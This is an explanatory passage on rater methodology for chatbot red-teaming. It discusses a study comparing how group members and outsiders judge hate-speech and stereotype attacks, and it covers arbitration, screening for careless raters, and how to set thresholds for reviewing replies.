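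To test the effect of matching, they also had outsiders rate some of the attacks on social groups.

| Rule | Members who said it was broken | Outsiders who said it was broken | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | Below 0.01 |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |

Members were clearly more likely to report hate speech, but the difference for stereotypes could easily be chance. For both rules together, the paper gives 45% for members but two figures for outsiders, 30% in the text and 39% in a table. Neither outsider figure fits with the 41% given for each rule separately, so the separate figures seem safer to use. Only 17% of the conversations had ratings from both members and outsiders, so the comparison is largely between ratings of different conversations.

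Members and outsiders differed in what they objected to as well as in how strict they were. Members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders seemed more likely to object when the chatbot failed to challenge something offensive the user had said. Matching made no significant difference to the success of attacks, so the study gives more support to matching raters than to matching red-teamers.

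The explanations showed that better guidelines could have prevented some disagreements, such as whether a fictional story containing stereotypes broke the rule. Weidinger and colleagues found that arbitrators generally weighed both arguments carefully, but did not test whether arbitration produced better labels. Their threshold for arbitration also missed some important disagreements. Two raters could reach opposite conclusions without an arbitrator seeing the case, because "probably not broken" and "probably broken" are only one step apart.

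Matching raters to the group an attack targets makes recruitment harder. The team couldn't find as many non-binary people, Asian men or Hispanic men as it wanted, so it tested fewer attacks on those groups. If a strict attention check had removed a few more people from these groups, some attacks could have had no qualified rater.

### Deciding whether there is a right answer

Some raters disagree because they are mistaken. If 30% of raters believe a false claim about a medicine, the developer shouldn't preserve their view as a minority opinion. Weidinger and colleagues point out that red-teaming must produce clear safety recommendations, even when several judgements are legitimate.

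Keeping careless raters can also create false minorities. Suppose that 5% of careful raters consider a reply harmful. If a fifth of all raters click at random between yes and no, the reported figure will be 14%. If 10% of raters in one country click at random and 40% in another, the reported figures will be about 10% and 23%, even though the share among careful raters is 5% in both. Research on disagreement therefore needs good screening at least as much as other research does, but the screening has to detect carelessness without favoring popular opinions.

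A developer can decide what kind of task it has by asking what would show that a rater was wrong. Running a program can show that it doesn't work, and a reference book can show that a dose is too high. Guidelines can also settle an answer. If the rule is that fictional stories count, a rater who ignores it has made a mistake, even if the rule is a bad one. People's reactions may be the only evidence of whether a joke is hurtful.

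If this is still unclear, the developer can ask several careful people to judge the same items independently, then show them one another's reasons and ask again. Someone who missed a sentence will usually change their answer, while someone with different values often won't. People may also give in to the majority, so the developer should keep both sets of answers. OpenAI's researchers agreed far more often on summaries they had discussed than on others, but this comparison can't show how much of the difference came from correcting mistakes.

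Many tasks mix fact and opinion, and separating them helps. Aroyo and colleagues asked about misinformation separately from bias and other harms, defining misinformation as demonstrably false or outdated claims. A developer could use gold questions for misinformation and rely on attention checks and repeated items for the rest.

The developer still has to turn opinions into a decision. It could openly set a threshold, such as reviewing any reply that at least 30% of the targeted group finds hateful. Estimating that share reliably takes more raters than most projects use. With five raters from the group, an estimate near 30% has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, and with 50 it is still about 6.
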